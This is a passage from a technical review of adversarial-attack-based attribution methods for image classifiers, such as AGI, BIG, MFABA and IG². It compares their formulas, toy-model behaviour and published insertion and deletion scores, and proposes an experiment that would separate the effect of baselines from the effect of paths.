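$$|\tilde{x}_j - x_j| \le \epsilon_j, \qquad \epsilon_j = \frac{x_j}{s} .$$

With $s = 20$, each pixel value can change by up to 5%. Averaging over random points in this box would not help, because to first order the rises and falls in the loss cancel out. The method therefore takes attack steps inside the box. For the untargeted attack, these are

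$$x^{k} = x + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(x^{k-1})\big).$$

Each new image starts from the photograph $x$ and uses the gradient from the previous image, so the images don't form a path that moves steadily away from $x$. This resembles NeFLAG's search for corners around the photograph. Local Attribution also runs targeted attacks towards the most probable wrong classes, whereas AGI mostly samples irrelevant ones. With 20 target classes and 20 steps for each attack, an explanation takes about 420 gradients.

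Each untargeted step gives pixel $j$ a credit of $\epsilon_j/2$ times its absolute slope. Since $\epsilon_j$ is proportional to the pixel's value, a pixel with a value of 0 gets no credit, the same fault as in IG with a black baseline. (If the software shifts the colours before classification, the value 0 may correspond to grey instead of black.)

Zhu and colleagues found that limits proportional to the pixel values gave better insertion scores than one fixed limit for every pixel. The insertion test may favour proportional limits because it starts from a black image. Inserting a black pixel there changes nothing, so fewer early insertions are wasted if dark pixels are ranked last.

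### A correction that changed the ranking

The same paper reports a problem in the public scoring code of several earlier methods, including AGI, BIG and MFABA. This code ranked the red, green and blue values separately and processed the same number from each list. Zhu and colleagues instead put all the values in a single ranking, and they published insertion scores from both procedures:

| Method | Inception-v3, separate | Inception-v3, single | ResNet-50, separate | ResNet-50, single | VGG16, separate | VGG16, single |
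|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.321 | 0.109 | 0.145 | 0.058 | 0.096 | 0.045 |
| Saliency map | 0.533 | 0.312 | 0.315 | 0.134 | 0.270 | 0.097 |
| MFABA | 0.538 | 0.323 | 0.320 | 0.146 | 0.279 | 0.114 |
| AGI | 0.572 | 0.404 | 0.501 | 0.415 | 0.397 | 0.329 |
| AttEXplore | 0.619 | 0.443 | 0.504 | 0.324 | 0.443 | 0.299 |
| Local Attribution | 0.646 | 0.544 | 0.550 | 0.520 | 0.437 | 0.421 |

Local Attribution led by about 0.1 on each network with a single ranking, but with separate rankings its lead was much smaller, and on VGG16 it came second to AttEXplore. On ResNet-50 and VGG16, AGI beat AttEXplore with a single ranking but not with separate rankings. AGI's lead over AttEXplore with a single ranking agrees with the later results from Yavari and colleagues.

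MFABA barely beat the saliency map under either procedure, although the MFABA paper had reported nearly twice the saliency map's insertion score on Inception-v3. A close result is unsurprising given the formulas. For any pixel whose slope keeps its sign during a step, MFABA's smooth version adds the average of the absolute slopes at the step's two ends. If the search is short and the slopes change little, MFABA's output is close to an absolute saliency map of the photograph.

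The paper repeats the experiments on a second set of ImageNet photographs, where Local Attribution also led on the three convolutional networks. But in the single-ranking table for that set, the MaxViT-T columns are exact copies of the VGG16 columns, so they provide no evidence about MaxViT-T.

### IG² and a path towards a real example

*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) takes nearly the opposite approach to Local Attribution. Its path is meant to leave the photograph's class completely and approach another one. Zhuo and Ge object that an ordinary adversarial example is unrealistic, because the attack only has to change the network's answer.

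IG² begins with a real example from another class, called the reference. For a photograph of a Doberman, the reference could be a photograph of a gorilla. Let $\phi$ be the features in the network's last hidden layer. Starting from the photograph $x$, the method searches for a change $\delta$ that makes the features match those of the reference $x^r$:

$$\min_\delta \;\lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x^r) \rVert^2 .$$

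Each step follows the gradient of this distance, scaled to unit length. The images along the way form the path, and the last one is the baseline. IG² then integrates the gradient of the model's output for the photograph's class from the baseline back to the photograph. A pixel's credit at each step is the product of two slopes, one for the original class and one for the distance to the reference, hence the "squared" in the name.

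IG² changes the image to bring it closer to a list of target features and continues until the distance stops falling, whereas AGI stops as soon as the false class scores highest. IG² also moves each pixel in proportion to its slope instead of moving them all equally, so pixels with little influence on the features hardly change.

Zhuo and Ge illustrate the benefit with the function $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ at the input (3, 3). On the straight line from (0, 0), $x_1$ is always larger than $x_2 - 1$, so IG gives the second input no credit, even though that input would keep the output at 2 if $x_1$ dropped to 0. IG² first lowers $x_1$ to 2, where the two terms are equal. It then has to lower both inputs to reduce the output further, and it ends at (0, 1), so the second input gets some credit. The exact division depends on the step size and how the software handles ties, because the second stage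 follows the kink of the function.

They also say that the new baseline lies close to real images of the other class, but the search doesn't guarantee this. It only requires the last layer's features to match, and it uses the same kind of gradient steps as an adversarial attack, with no limit on the distance. The result could match a gorilla's last-layer features and still look like a Doberman with added noise.

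On ImageNet with Inception-v3, IG² did well on versions of the insertion and deletion tests. Its insertion score was 0.656, compared with 0.476 for IG, 0.545 for Guided IG and 0.557 for expected gradients. Its deletion score was 0.115, almost the same as the 0.116 for expected gradients. Its insertion advantage was smaller on a set of written questions, where it scored 0.942 and expected gradients scored 0.940. The comparison didn't include AGI, BIG or MFABA, so it doesn't show whether matching a real example works better than an ordinary attack.

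Zhuo and Ge tested the baseline and the path separately, using maps of defects on silicon wafers. With a straight line, replacing the black baseline with the new one raised the insertion score from 0.829 to 0.842. Keeping the new baseline and switching to the IG² path raised it further, to 0.898. The baseline mattered much more for agreement with areas marked by experts, raising that score from 0.732 to 0.845, while the path added only 0.004.

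These results require a lot of computation. IG² usually needs about ten references, and each requires one set of gradients to find the path and another to integrate along it. With the 500 steps used for ImageNet, that makes about 10,000 gradients per explanation. Zhuo and Ge put the running time at 10 to 20 times that of IG.

They also tested choosing the rival classes by relevance, which Pan and colleagues had only suggested for AGI. References from the network's highest-ranked classes improved the insertion score from 0.876 to 0.901 for photographs with a distracting object, such as a musician holding a saxophone. For objects on a plain background, random classes did better, at 0.568 against 0.537. Random classes also scored slightly higher over the whole set, because about 72% of the photographs had a plain background.

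## Whether the starting point or the curve makes the difference

AGI changes both of IG's free choices by starting from an adversarial example instead of a black image and following the attack's path instead of a straight line. Pan and colleagues list these as the only two differences between the methods, so AGI's higher insertion scores don't show which change helps. Kavak and Wachinger found the same problem in newer methods that take their paths from image generators, and ran the kind of controlled comparison that AGI lacks.

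### A straight line plus a bend

We can write any path from a baseline $x'$ to an input $x$ as the straight line between them plus a deviation $\xi$:

$$\gamma(t) = x' + t\,(x - x') + \xi(t), \qquad \xi(0) = \xi(1) = 0 .$$

Two rules therefore define a path method, one for choosing $x'$ and one for choosing $\xi$. The choice of $x'$ can be random, as in expected gradients, or depend on the input, as in AGI.

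Fix the two end points, and let $\Delta_j$ be pixel $j$'s credit along the bent path minus its credit along the straight line. Completeness holds for both paths, so both sets of credits add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, and

$$\sum_j \Delta_j = \big[F(x) - F(x')\big] - \big[F(x) - F(x')\big] = 0 .$$

A bend can give one pixel more credit only by taking it from others.

For some models a bend has no effect at all. Suppose the output is a sum of functions of one pixel each, $F(x) = b + \sum_j g_j(x_j)$. The slope for pixel $j$ is then $g_j'(x_j)$, which doesn't depend on any other pixel, and the path integral becomes

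$$A_j^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 g_j'\big(\gamma_j(t)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_j(t)}{dt}\,dt = g_j(x_j) - g_j(x'_j).$$

The result no longer depends on the route, so every $\Delta_j$ is 0. A bend matters only when pixels interact, meaning the value of one pixel changes the slope for another.

Kavak and Wachinger also derive how credit shifts as a path gradually changes shape. The shift depends on the mixed second derivatives, which measure how much changing one pixel alters the output's slope with respect to another. With two pixels and two paths that don't cross, the credit moved is the mixed derivative integrated over the area between the paths. For the product $x_1 x_2$ this derivative is 1 everywhere, so the credit moved equals the area. In the earlier example of broken symmetry, the attack went from (1, 1) through (0.9, 1.1) and (0.8, 1.0) to (0.9, 0.9). This route and the straight line enclose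 a square of area 0.02, so the attack's route moves 0.02 of credit from the second pixel to the first. The straight line gives each pixel 0.095, and the attack's route gives them 0.115 and 0.075.

Inside one linear region of a ReLU network, the logits' mixed derivatives are all 0, so any effect of bending the path on a logit's attributions comes from the edges between regions. The effect could still be large because these edges are so dense around ordinary images.

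How the path bends also limits which pixels can receive credit. If a pixel starts at its final value, Guided IG, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, never changes it and so gives it no credit. AGI may change that pixel and then return it to its starting value, so the pixel can receive credit.

### Paths from image generators

Since 2024, several methods have taken their paths from image generators, because a classifier's gradients may be more reliable on images a generator might produce than on darkened photographs. A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it a little at a time. Running this process backwards from a photograph gives the noise image that the generator would turn into that photograph, and the images in between form a curved path. Flow-matching models work similarly, but they learn a direction of movement at every point and usually follow straighter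 paths.

These methods also replace the black baseline with noise, so their scores have the same ambiguity as AGI's. Kavak and Wachinger found further problems in three of them:

- DDPath averages gradients without multiplying them by the steps. For the function $F(x) = x$ it always returns 1, even if the input has moved only from 0 to 0.5.
- DiffIG trains its guidance on the difference between insertion and deletion, which is also the score it reports. Yet with the guidance switched off, it keeps 96% to 99% of its best score.
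- OTFlowSHAP relies on optimal transport, which pairs noise images with photographs so that the average squared distance within pairs is as small as possible. The exact solution joins each pair by a straight line, so a perfect version of the method would just be IG from a well-matched noise image.

They also quote a rare independent result for AGI, from the DiffIG paper. Faithfulness correlation measures whether removing random groups of pixels lowers the output more when their total attribution is larger. On 370 photographs of pets, AGI scored −0.004, DiffIG −0.003 and Guided IG −0.009, which is practically no correlation. However, the test used the absolute values of the attributions, so evidence against a class counted the same as evidence for it.

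### Removing one ingredient at a time

For their own experiment, Kavak and Wachinger used correctly classified photographs: 1,000 from ImageNet, 1,480 of pets and 1,020 of flowers. They explained the true class's logit in two classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer PVT-v2-B2, which gave six settings. They compared fifteen methods on nine measures. Five of the measures, including insertion and deletion, test faithfulness. Three check whether high attributions fall on the object, and these couldn't be used for the flowers because that dataset has no object outlines. The last checks whether the map changes when the method explains a different class.

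They tested four versions of each generator-based explanation, all with about 100 steps:

- The generated path runs from the photograph's own noise image to the photograph along the generator's curve.
- The straight line joins the same two end points.
- The shuffled version draws a straight line from a noise image that belongs to a different photograph.
- The random version draws a straight line from newly sampled noise and needs no generator.

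One generator was PixelDiT, a flow-matching model, and the other was a diffusion model from OpenAI. These are the average scores over the six settings:

| Version | Deletion, PixelDiT | Insertion, PixelDiT | Deletion, diffusion | Insertion, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| Straight line | 0.137 | 0.333 | 0.137 | 0.334 |
| Shuffled noise | 0.125 | 0.342 | 0.127 | 0.342 |
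| Random noise | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.127 | 0.347 |

All four beat IG from a black baseline, which scored 0.264 on deletion and 0.277 on insertion. Random noise did at least as well as the generators' curves on both scores, although sampling it takes almost no computation.

Kavak and Wachinger also compared the versions photograph by photograph. They counted a win only if the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Each row covers 48 combinations of setting and measure:

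| Comparison | Generator | Wins for the first | No difference detected | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line or generated path | PixelDiT | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Straight line or generated path | diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Shuffled or own noise | PixelDiT | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Shuffled or own noise | diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| Random noise or generated path | PixelDiT | 23 | 20 | 5 |
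| Random noise or generated path | diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |

With the diffusion model, straightening the path improved the deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation scores in all six settings. Part of this improvement may come from numerical error, because a strongly curved path needs longer steps, which make the sum less accurate. The test can't separate this effect from that of the path's shape.

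PixelDiT's curve did better against the straight line than the paper's summary suggests. Six of its 13 wins came from monotonicity correlation, which measures whether the ranking of groups of pixels by attribution matches their effects on the output. The curve won on this measure in every setting, averaging 0.277 against 0.241. Across all five faithfulness measures, the curve won 11 of 30 comparisons and the straight line won none. The straight line's ten wins were all on the measures of location and class sensitivity.

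These counts fit Kavak and Wachinger's more cautious conclusion, that curves give no consistent gain, but not their claim that straightening "preserves or significantly improves attribution quality". PixelDiT's curve improved the average deletion and insertion scores by only about 0.001 and 0.002. Kavak and Wachinger acknowledge that failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that two versions are equally good.

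Matching the noise to the photograph didn't help either. Shuffled noise gave better deletion scores for both generators in all six settings. In the medical experiments in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, a baseline made from the same patient's scan worked best, but a healthy version of a scan differs from the original mainly where the disease is, while a noise image has no such relation to its photograph. An adversarial example shares almost all its visible content with the photograph, so the shuffling result may not apply to AGI.

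### Averaging over random noise

Kavak and Wachinger's own method, Expected Gaussian IG, averages straight-line IG over $M$ independent noise images:

$$\mathrm{EG}^{\text{noise}}_j(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{IG}_j\big(x;\, x'^{(m)}\big).$$

Pixel values were scaled to run from −1 to 1. Each baseline value was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then clipped to that range. With 16 baselines, the deletion score was 0.090 and the insertion score was 0.458. The method ranked first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two.

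Switching IG from a black baseline to a single noise baseline raised the insertion score by about 0.07 with the same number of gradients. Averaging over 16 noise baselines added another 0.11 but used 16 times as many gradients.

Some of this gain may come from the test. Kavak and Wachinger fill removed pixels with the average colour of the training images, to avoid favouring methods with a black baseline. Both that colour and the average of the noise are close to middle grey. IG averaged over noise therefore tends to give little credit to pixels near middle grey, and replacing those pixels changes the image very little, so the test favours this ranking. Martino and Tschiatschek suspect a similar advantage for Blur IG, a path method that gradually sharpens a blurred image, because their test removes pixels by blurring. The comparison between generated and straight paths doesn't have this problem,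 since both start from the same noise image.

A further control kept one noise baseline and averaged 16 randomly bent paths from it, with each pixel moving at its own random pace. Averaging over baselines won 40 of 48 comparisons with this control and lost one. Kavak and Wachinger call path design "overrated", but their averages suggest that bent paths have some value:

| Method | Baselines | Paths × steps | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness correlation |
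|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 1 | 1 × 100 | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 |
| Nine bent paths | 1 | 9 × 11 | 0.114 | 0.398 | 0.052 |
| 16 bent paths | 1 | 16 × 100 | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.078 |
| 16 straight lines | 16 | 16 × 100 | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 |

For about the same number of gradients, nine short, bent paths did better than one straight line on both deletion and insertion, but worse on faithfulness correlation. Even 16 full-length bent paths barely improved on the straight line's faithfulness correlation. The path therefore appears to matter less when judged by faithfulness correlation than by insertion and deletion, the only two of these scores that most papers on AGI and its successors consider.

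### A good route can compensate for a bad start

The benefit of a route also depends on where it starts. Kim and colleagues combined three routes with three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs. The table shows insertion minus deletion for ResNet18:

| Baseline | Straight line | Guided IG | Spectral path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
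| Blurred photograph | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

The spectral path, which adds broad shapes before fine texture, raised the score by 0.19 over the straight line when both started from black. It added only 0.01 when they started from a blurred photograph, and Guided IG's path made the score slightly worse there. Replacing black with the blurred photograph raised the straight line's score by 0.15. Combining the spectral path with the blurred photograph gave a score of 0.314, less than the 0.345 for the spectral path from black.

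This makes it harder to generalise from the generator experiment, where every curve started from noise, which may have left little room for improvement. In the same study, Guided IG from a black baseline beat IG on average on seven of the nine measures.

For paths that follow a classifier's gradients, as AGI's does, the closest evidence comes from the silicon-wafer images on which Zhuo and Ge tested IG², which moves the input's features towards those of another class. Besides the straight line and IG²'s own path, they tried Guided IG's path from the same baseline:

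| Route from the same baseline | Insertion | Deletion | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.842 | 0.041 | 0.845 |
| Guided IG's path | 0.819 | 0.037 | 0.781 |
| IG²'s own path | 0.898 | 0.036 | 0.849 |

Both curves use the classifier's gradients, but only IG²'s own path improved all three scores. A curve that suits its starting point can evidently help, at least on this one dataset. Zhuo and Ge don't consider their baseline an adversarial example, because they don't limit its distance from the input.

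### What AGI's credits combine

For one false class $i$ with adversarial example $x'_i$, the credit that AGI computes for pixel $j$ has three parts:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_{i,j} = \mathrm{IG}_j(x;\, x'_i) + \Delta_{i,j} + e_{i,j}.$$

The first part is straight-line IG from the adversarial example, the second is the effect of the curve, and the third is the numerical error from large steps. The curve's effects sum to 0 over all pixels, but the numerical errors don't necessarily.

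In the earlier two-pixel example, the attack happened to move in a straight line, so the second part was 0 and AGI differed from straight-line IG only by numerical error.

AGI also adds up maps from 20 false classes, so it has 20 starting points. The results for noise baselines suggest that averaging over starting points could explain much of the rise in AGI's insertion score as the number of classes grew, whether or not the paths are curved.

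Pan and colleagues straightened AGI's paths while keeping its adversarial examples, but they published only pictures of the results. BIG, by Wang and colleagues, uses a straight line from an adversarial example and mostly scored higher than AGI when both were compared with hand-drawn boxes. However, BIG also uses different attacks, looks for the closest adversarial example instead of aiming at random classes, and explains a logit instead of a probability. Martino and Tschiatschek tested AGI on six classifiers, but they didn't test the starting point and the curve separately.

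### The missing comparison

As of December 2026, no study appears to have published scores for AGI with its starting points and paths separated. The experiment would need only a few changes to AGI's code. For each photograph and false class, researchers would run the attack once, save every image along the way, and calculate these versions:

| Version | Starting image | Route | What it would test |
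|---|---|---|---|
| Original AGI | adversarial example | attack path, one gradient per step | reference |
| Fine AGI | same adversarial example | attack path, many gradients per step | numerical error, compared with original AGI |
| Straight AGI | same adversarial example | straight line | the curve, compared with fine AGI |
| Swapped start | another photograph's adversarial example | straight line | the match between start and photograph |
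| Swapped attack | this photograph plus another's attack pattern | straight line | whether the attack must fit the photograph |
| Noise | random noise | straight line | the adversarial start, compared with straight AGI |

There are two swapped versions because exchanging starting images in AGI breaks the match between baseline and input but also makes the distance between them far larger. In the generator experiment, shuffling replaced one noise image with another. In AGI, an adversarial koala still looks like a photograph of a koala, so using it as the baseline for an elephant is almost the same as using an ordinary training image. The other version adds the koala's attack pattern to the elephant. This keeps the distance about the same, but the network may still recognise the elephant, which would leave little change in output to explain.

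Noise baselines should get the same number of gradients as AGI. AGI uses at most 800, which is enough for 20 noise baselines with 40 steps each. When comparing fine and straight AGI, accuracy matters more than using the same number of gradients. Both need enough steps for the credits to add up to the true change in output, because otherwise numerical error could be mistaken for an effect of the curve.

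All versions should explain the same output, and every version that starts from an attack should use the same false classes. Results for searches that reached the step limit should be reported separately, because those searches didn't find an adversarial example for the chosen class. The tests should fill missing pixels in several ways, so that no baseline gains from resembling the fill colour, and should include faithfulness correlation with signed attributions. If straight AGI did as well as fine AGI on all these tests, users could drop the curve but would still need the attack to find their starting images, unless starting from noise worked equally well.

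## The methods compared on one small model and across published scores

Until researchers run that experiment, the clearest way to see what each method measures is to apply them all to a model small enough to check by hand. Let a network choose the true class when the score

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 - x_2$$

is above 0, and a rival class when it is below 0. At the input (1, 2) the score is 1. The slopes are 3 and −1 everywhere, so the methods can't disagree about the gradient. They differ only in the point they compare the input with.

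### Four divisions of credit

IG from a baseline of (0, 0) multiplies each slope by the change in its feature:

$$\mathrm{IG} = (3 \times 1,\; -1 \times 2) = (3, -2).$$

The second feature counts against the class, because raising it from 0 to 2 lowered the score by 2.

AGI with a step of 0.1 lowers the first feature and raises the second, since both changes favour the rival. Each step takes 0.4 off the score, which falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.2 and then −0.2. The search stops there, after three steps, at (0.7, 2.3):

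$$\mathrm{AGI} = \big(3 \times (1 - 0.7),\; -1 \times (2 - 2.3)\big) = (0.9, 0.3).$$

BIG starts from the closest boundary point, which lies along the direction of the slopes:

$$x' = (1, 2) - \frac{1}{3^2 + 1^2}\,(3, -1) = (0.7, 2.1), \qquad \mathrm{BIG} = (3 \times 0.3,\; -1 \times -0.1) = (0.9, 0.1).$$

NeFLAG with a radius of 0.1 and one sample moves each feature by 0.1 and stops at (0.9, 2.1), wherever its random search began:

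$$\mathrm{NeFLAG} = (3 \times 0.1,\; -1 \times -0.1) = (0.3, 0.1).$$

The score at that point is still 0.6, so NeFLAG never reaches the boundary here. MFABA's smooth version would give the same credits as AGI, because the two slopes it averages are equal.

Other inputs show what the adversarial methods leave out:

| Input | Score | IG | AGI | BIG | NeFLAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (3, −2) | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.1) |
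| (2, 5) | 1 | (6, −5) | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| (1, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | (2.4, 0.8) | (2.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.1) |

AGI and NeFLAG always divide the credit 3 to 1, and BIG always divides it 9 to 1. With weights $w_j$, a step or radius of $\varepsilon$, and $n$ steps, the formulas are

$$\mathrm{AGI}_j = n\varepsilon\,|w_j|, \qquad \mathrm{BIG}_j = f(x)\,\frac{w_j^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}, \qquad \mathrm{NeFLAG}_j = \varepsilon\,|w_j| .$$

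None of them contains the feature's own value $x_j$. The input affects AGI and BIG only through the total score, which determines how far away the boundary is. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* derives a result that explains this for AGI and NeFLAG. When every feature may change by the same amount, the most damaging change to a linear model's input depends only on the label and the signs of the weights.

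Explaining a probability instead of the score doesn't alter the proportions. The same paper proves that if a model's output $F$ depends on the input only through $w^\top x$, then

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = \big[F(x) - F(x')\big]\,\frac{(x_j - x'_j)\,w_j}{w^\top (x - x')} .$$

If $F = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.73 for both IG and BIG. IG's credits shrink to (0.69, −0.46) and BIG's to (0.21, 0.02).

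### What contributed and what would flip the decision

Suppose the model decides on loans, with $x_1$ as income and $x_2$ as debt. Under IG, income adds 3 to the applicant's score and debt subtracts 2, compared with someone who has neither. AGI gives debt a positive credit of 0.3, because the applicant has less debt than the altered applicant whom the bank would refuse. The comparison is correct, but anyone who reads the credits as reasons for approval will conclude that the debt helped.

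AGI is better than IG at showing which changes would overturn the decision. A unit of income matters three times as much as a unit of debt, and AGI credits them in that ratio. IG gives debt no credit when the applicant has none, although a debt of more than 3 would lead to a refusal.

IG's minus sign for the debt isn't a fixed property of the feature either, since IG would give it a credit of +1 from a baseline of (0, 3). A person using IG chooses one baseline for all applicants, so a feature can count for or against any of them. An attack instead produces a new baseline for each applicant by moving every feature in the direction that lowers the score. Undoing each move raises the score, so no feature can get negative credit.

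Wang and colleagues argued that only the boundary's normal vector faithfully explains a linear classifier. Here the normal is (3, −1), the same as the plain saliency map. Neither AGI nor BIG returns this vector, because both multiply the slopes by the displacement, which removes the minus sign.

### How more classes change the signs

With a third class, AGI can give negative credit. Let the logits be

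$$S_t = 3x_1, \qquad S_a = x_2, \qquad S_b = 6 - 2x_2 ,$$

so that the true class $t$ and the rival $a$ still differ by $3x_1 - x_2$. At (1, 2) the probabilities are 0.58 for $t$ and 0.21 for each of the others. Raising $x_2$ now helps both $t$ and $a$, because $b$ loses more than $a$ gains.

The attack towards $a$ therefore raises $x_2$, which also raises the true class's probability. On the first step, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two features get credits of 0.073 and −0.012. The attack towards $b$ lowers $x_2$ instead, and its first step gives credits of 0.073 and +0.012. When AGI adds the two maps, the second feature's credits from these first steps cancel.

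The input's values also matter again. If $x_2$ is 2.5 instead of 2, class $b$ has a probability of only 0.08, and raising $x_2$ lowers the true class's probability. The second feature's first credit against $a$ changes from −0.012 to +0.011. But $x_2$ affects the credit only through the slopes, so AGI still doesn't measure how much the feature added or took away compared with its absence.

BIG can give negative credit even with two classes, because it explains the true class's logit alone. If the logits are $S_t = 3x_1 + x_2$ and $S_a = 2x_2$, their difference is still $3x_1 - x_2$, so the predictions and the closest boundary point stay the same. But the slope of $S_t$ for the second feature is now 1, so BIG's credits become (0.9, −0.1). NeFLAG attacks the same output it explains, so it gives negative credit only where a slope changes sign during the search.

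### Inception-v3 in four papers

Real networks are far from linear, and researchers have mostly compared the methods by insertion and deletion scores. Four papers report both scores for AGI and IG on the same network, Inception-v3:

| Paper | AGI insertion | IG insertion | Saliency insertion | AGI deletion | IG deletion | Saliency deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues (AGI) | 0.561 | 0.294 | 0.537 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.036 |
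| Li and colleagues (NeFLAG) | 0.480 | 0.375 | not tested | 0.059 | 0.122 | not tested |
| *MFABA* | 0.463 | 0.322 | 0.279 | 0.059 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Zhu and colleagues (AttEXplore++) | 0.423 | 0.227 | 0.198 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.030 |

AGI has a higher insertion score than IG in all four papers, by 0.105 to 0.267. IG has a lower, and therefore better, deletion score in three of them.

The published results vary most for the saliency map. It nearly matches AGI in the first paper, but its insertion score is well under half of AGI's in the last. The later papers alone would make AGI seem far better than a single gradient.

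Li and colleagues prefer the insertion score minus the deletion score. Both tests run the network on damaged images, so the researchers expect subtraction to cancel part of the damage's effect. AGI also scores higher than IG on this measure, by 0.127 to 0.251.

The results from these four papers aren't independent confirmations. Dongxiao Zhu is an author of the AGI, NeFLAG and MFABA papers, and several of MFABA's other authors wrote the AttEXplore++ paper. In each paper, the new method it introduced also had the best insertion score on this network. The order of the older methods changed even between papers with shared authors. The MFABA paper ranked MFABA first, then BIG, then AGI, while the AttEXplore++ paper ranked AGI highest of the three, then MFABA, then BIG.

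### Why the numbers differ

Zhang and McMillan warn in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* that insertion and deletion scores change with the images, the class explained, the preprocessing, the replacement pixels and the number of points on the curve. They therefore recomputed every method's scores under one procedure. The four papers above each used their own procedure, and none isolates the cause of the differences.

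The saliency map's scores in Pan et al. and Zhu et al. differ by 0.339, which is too large to be explained by random sampling of images. Both papers used 1,000 images. A score for one image lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the average over 1,000 random images has a standard error of at most 0.016. The gap is about 15 times the largest possible standard error of the difference between two such averages. Different selection criteria, such as keeping only confident predictions, could matter more because the insertion curve ends at the intact image's probability.

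The choice of replacement pixels can greatly affect the insertion score. When Zhang and McMillan ran one of their methods on 500 images with VGG16, the score was 0.487 with a plain filling and 0.628 with a blurred copy of the image. They recomputed the maps for each filling, so the difference isn't due to the test alone.

Li and colleagues averaged deletion scores from two tests, one filling removed pixels with black and the other with a blurred image, which might explain why IG lost on deletion only in their paper. If IG's black-fill score matched the 0.032 in the AGI paper, its blurred-fill score would have to be about 0.21 to produce their average of 0.122. The same calculation for AGI gives only 0.07. Blurring scattered pixels removes little information, so the blurred filling could plausibly hurt IG's pixel ranking more than AGI's. This is conjecture, because Li and colleagues published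 only the averages.

The same arithmetic does not explain AGI's insertion score. The blurred round would have had to score about 0.40 to bring the average down from 0.561 to 0.480, but blurring usually raises insertion scores, so something else must have changed as well.

Processing is a strong candidate. The ranking of colour values, discussed earlier, is one part of it, and the treatment of signs is another.

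*MFABA* may have ranked signed slopes while Pan and colleagues ranked absolute ones, though this is a guess about both papers. Ranking signed slopes would lower the saliency map's insertion score, as it did for the plain gradient in the controlled comparison by Kavak and Wachinger.

Another possibility is that Pan and colleagues scored the clipped maps they displayed. The paper doesn't say which version they scored. If the maps were clipped, four fifths of the pixels were tied, and their order depended on how the software sorts ties. Some sorting rules would fill in the picture row by row, in solid strips.

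### Results from other groups

Researchers outside these groups have also tested AGI, mostly when introducing their own methods, as Wang and colleagues did with BIG.

The average distance between the IG and AGI maps was 13.52 on an ordinary ImageNet network, but between 0.36 and 1.19 on three adversarially trained networks. This suggests that the choice of method matters most on ordinary networks, though part of the drop may come from smaller gradients, which shrink both maps.

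Two broad recent comparisons do not include AGI. Kavak and Wachinger tested fifteen methods, and Zhang and McMillan tested eleven existing ones alongside their own. Their results still help to interpret AGI's scores because both studies also examine the tests themselves.

### Why insertion can reward broad coverage

On a linear model, IG would score best on both tests, assuming the baseline and the blank image are both zero. The model's score after inserting some features is the sum of their contributions, so it is highest when the features with the largest contributions go in first. IG ranks features in this order. The same reasoning applies to deletion.

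AGI ranks the features by the size of their weights. For example, suppose the small model has a third feature, so that the score is $3x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$, and the input is (1, 2, 1). IG inserts the first feature, then the third, then the second, and the score goes from 0 to 3, then 3.5, then 1.5. AGI inserts the first, then the second, then the third, and the score goes from 0 to 3, then 1, then 1.5.

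AGI's large leads in insertion score on real networks must therefore come from nonlinearity, that is, from pixels whose effects depend on other pixels. One such effect has little to do with what the network relied on. A convolutional network first detects small patterns such as edges, often in squares of 3 by 3 pixels. If 5% of the pixels are scattered at random over a blank canvas, the chance that a given square has all nine of its pixels is about two in a trillion. Even with half the pixels present, it is only 0.2%. If the 5% instead form one solid square in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, over 90% of them have all their neighbours.

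A map that marks one broad patch on the object therefore gives the network usable patterns early in the test. The map doesn't have to single out the part of the object that mattered, as long as the patch includes it.

Zhang and McMillan's scores fit this account. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth blobs enlarged from a coarse grid, scored 0.563 on insertion, while IG scored 0.154, the lowest of all. On deletion, IG had the best score, 0.065, and Grad-CAM had 0.139. The pattern was the same with VGG16.

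In the AttEXplore++ paper, AGI's insertion lead over IG was between 0.196 and 0.267 on three convolutional networks, but only about 0.08 on the transformers MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 processes the image in squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so it may cope better with missing neighbours. This explanation is a guess, and it fits MaxViT-T less well because that model also contains convolutions.

*MFABA* includes a third test, the accuracy information curve, on which AGI has no advantage. It starts from a blurred image and tracks accuracy against the amount of information restored, instead of the number of pixels. IG scored slightly higher than AGI on Inception-v3 (0.5180 to 0.5178), ResNet-50 and VGG16. All the methods scored between 0.515 and 0.539 on Inception-v3, so the test barely separated them there. Still, AGI's lead of 0.141 on the insertion test in the same paper does not appear on this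 one.

A simple control would be to blur each method's map slightly before ranking the pixels. If IG's insertion score then rose to match AGI's, coverage would explain most of the gap.

### When altered images mislead both scores

Zhu and colleagues treat insertion as the main score, for the same reason that Pan and colleagues gave. But one of their results suggests that insertion also has problems. With Inception-v3, expected gradients scored 0.304 on insertion and 0.301 on deletion. A random order of pixels would also produce near-equal scores on average, because inserting pixels in one order passes through the same images as deleting them in the reverse order.

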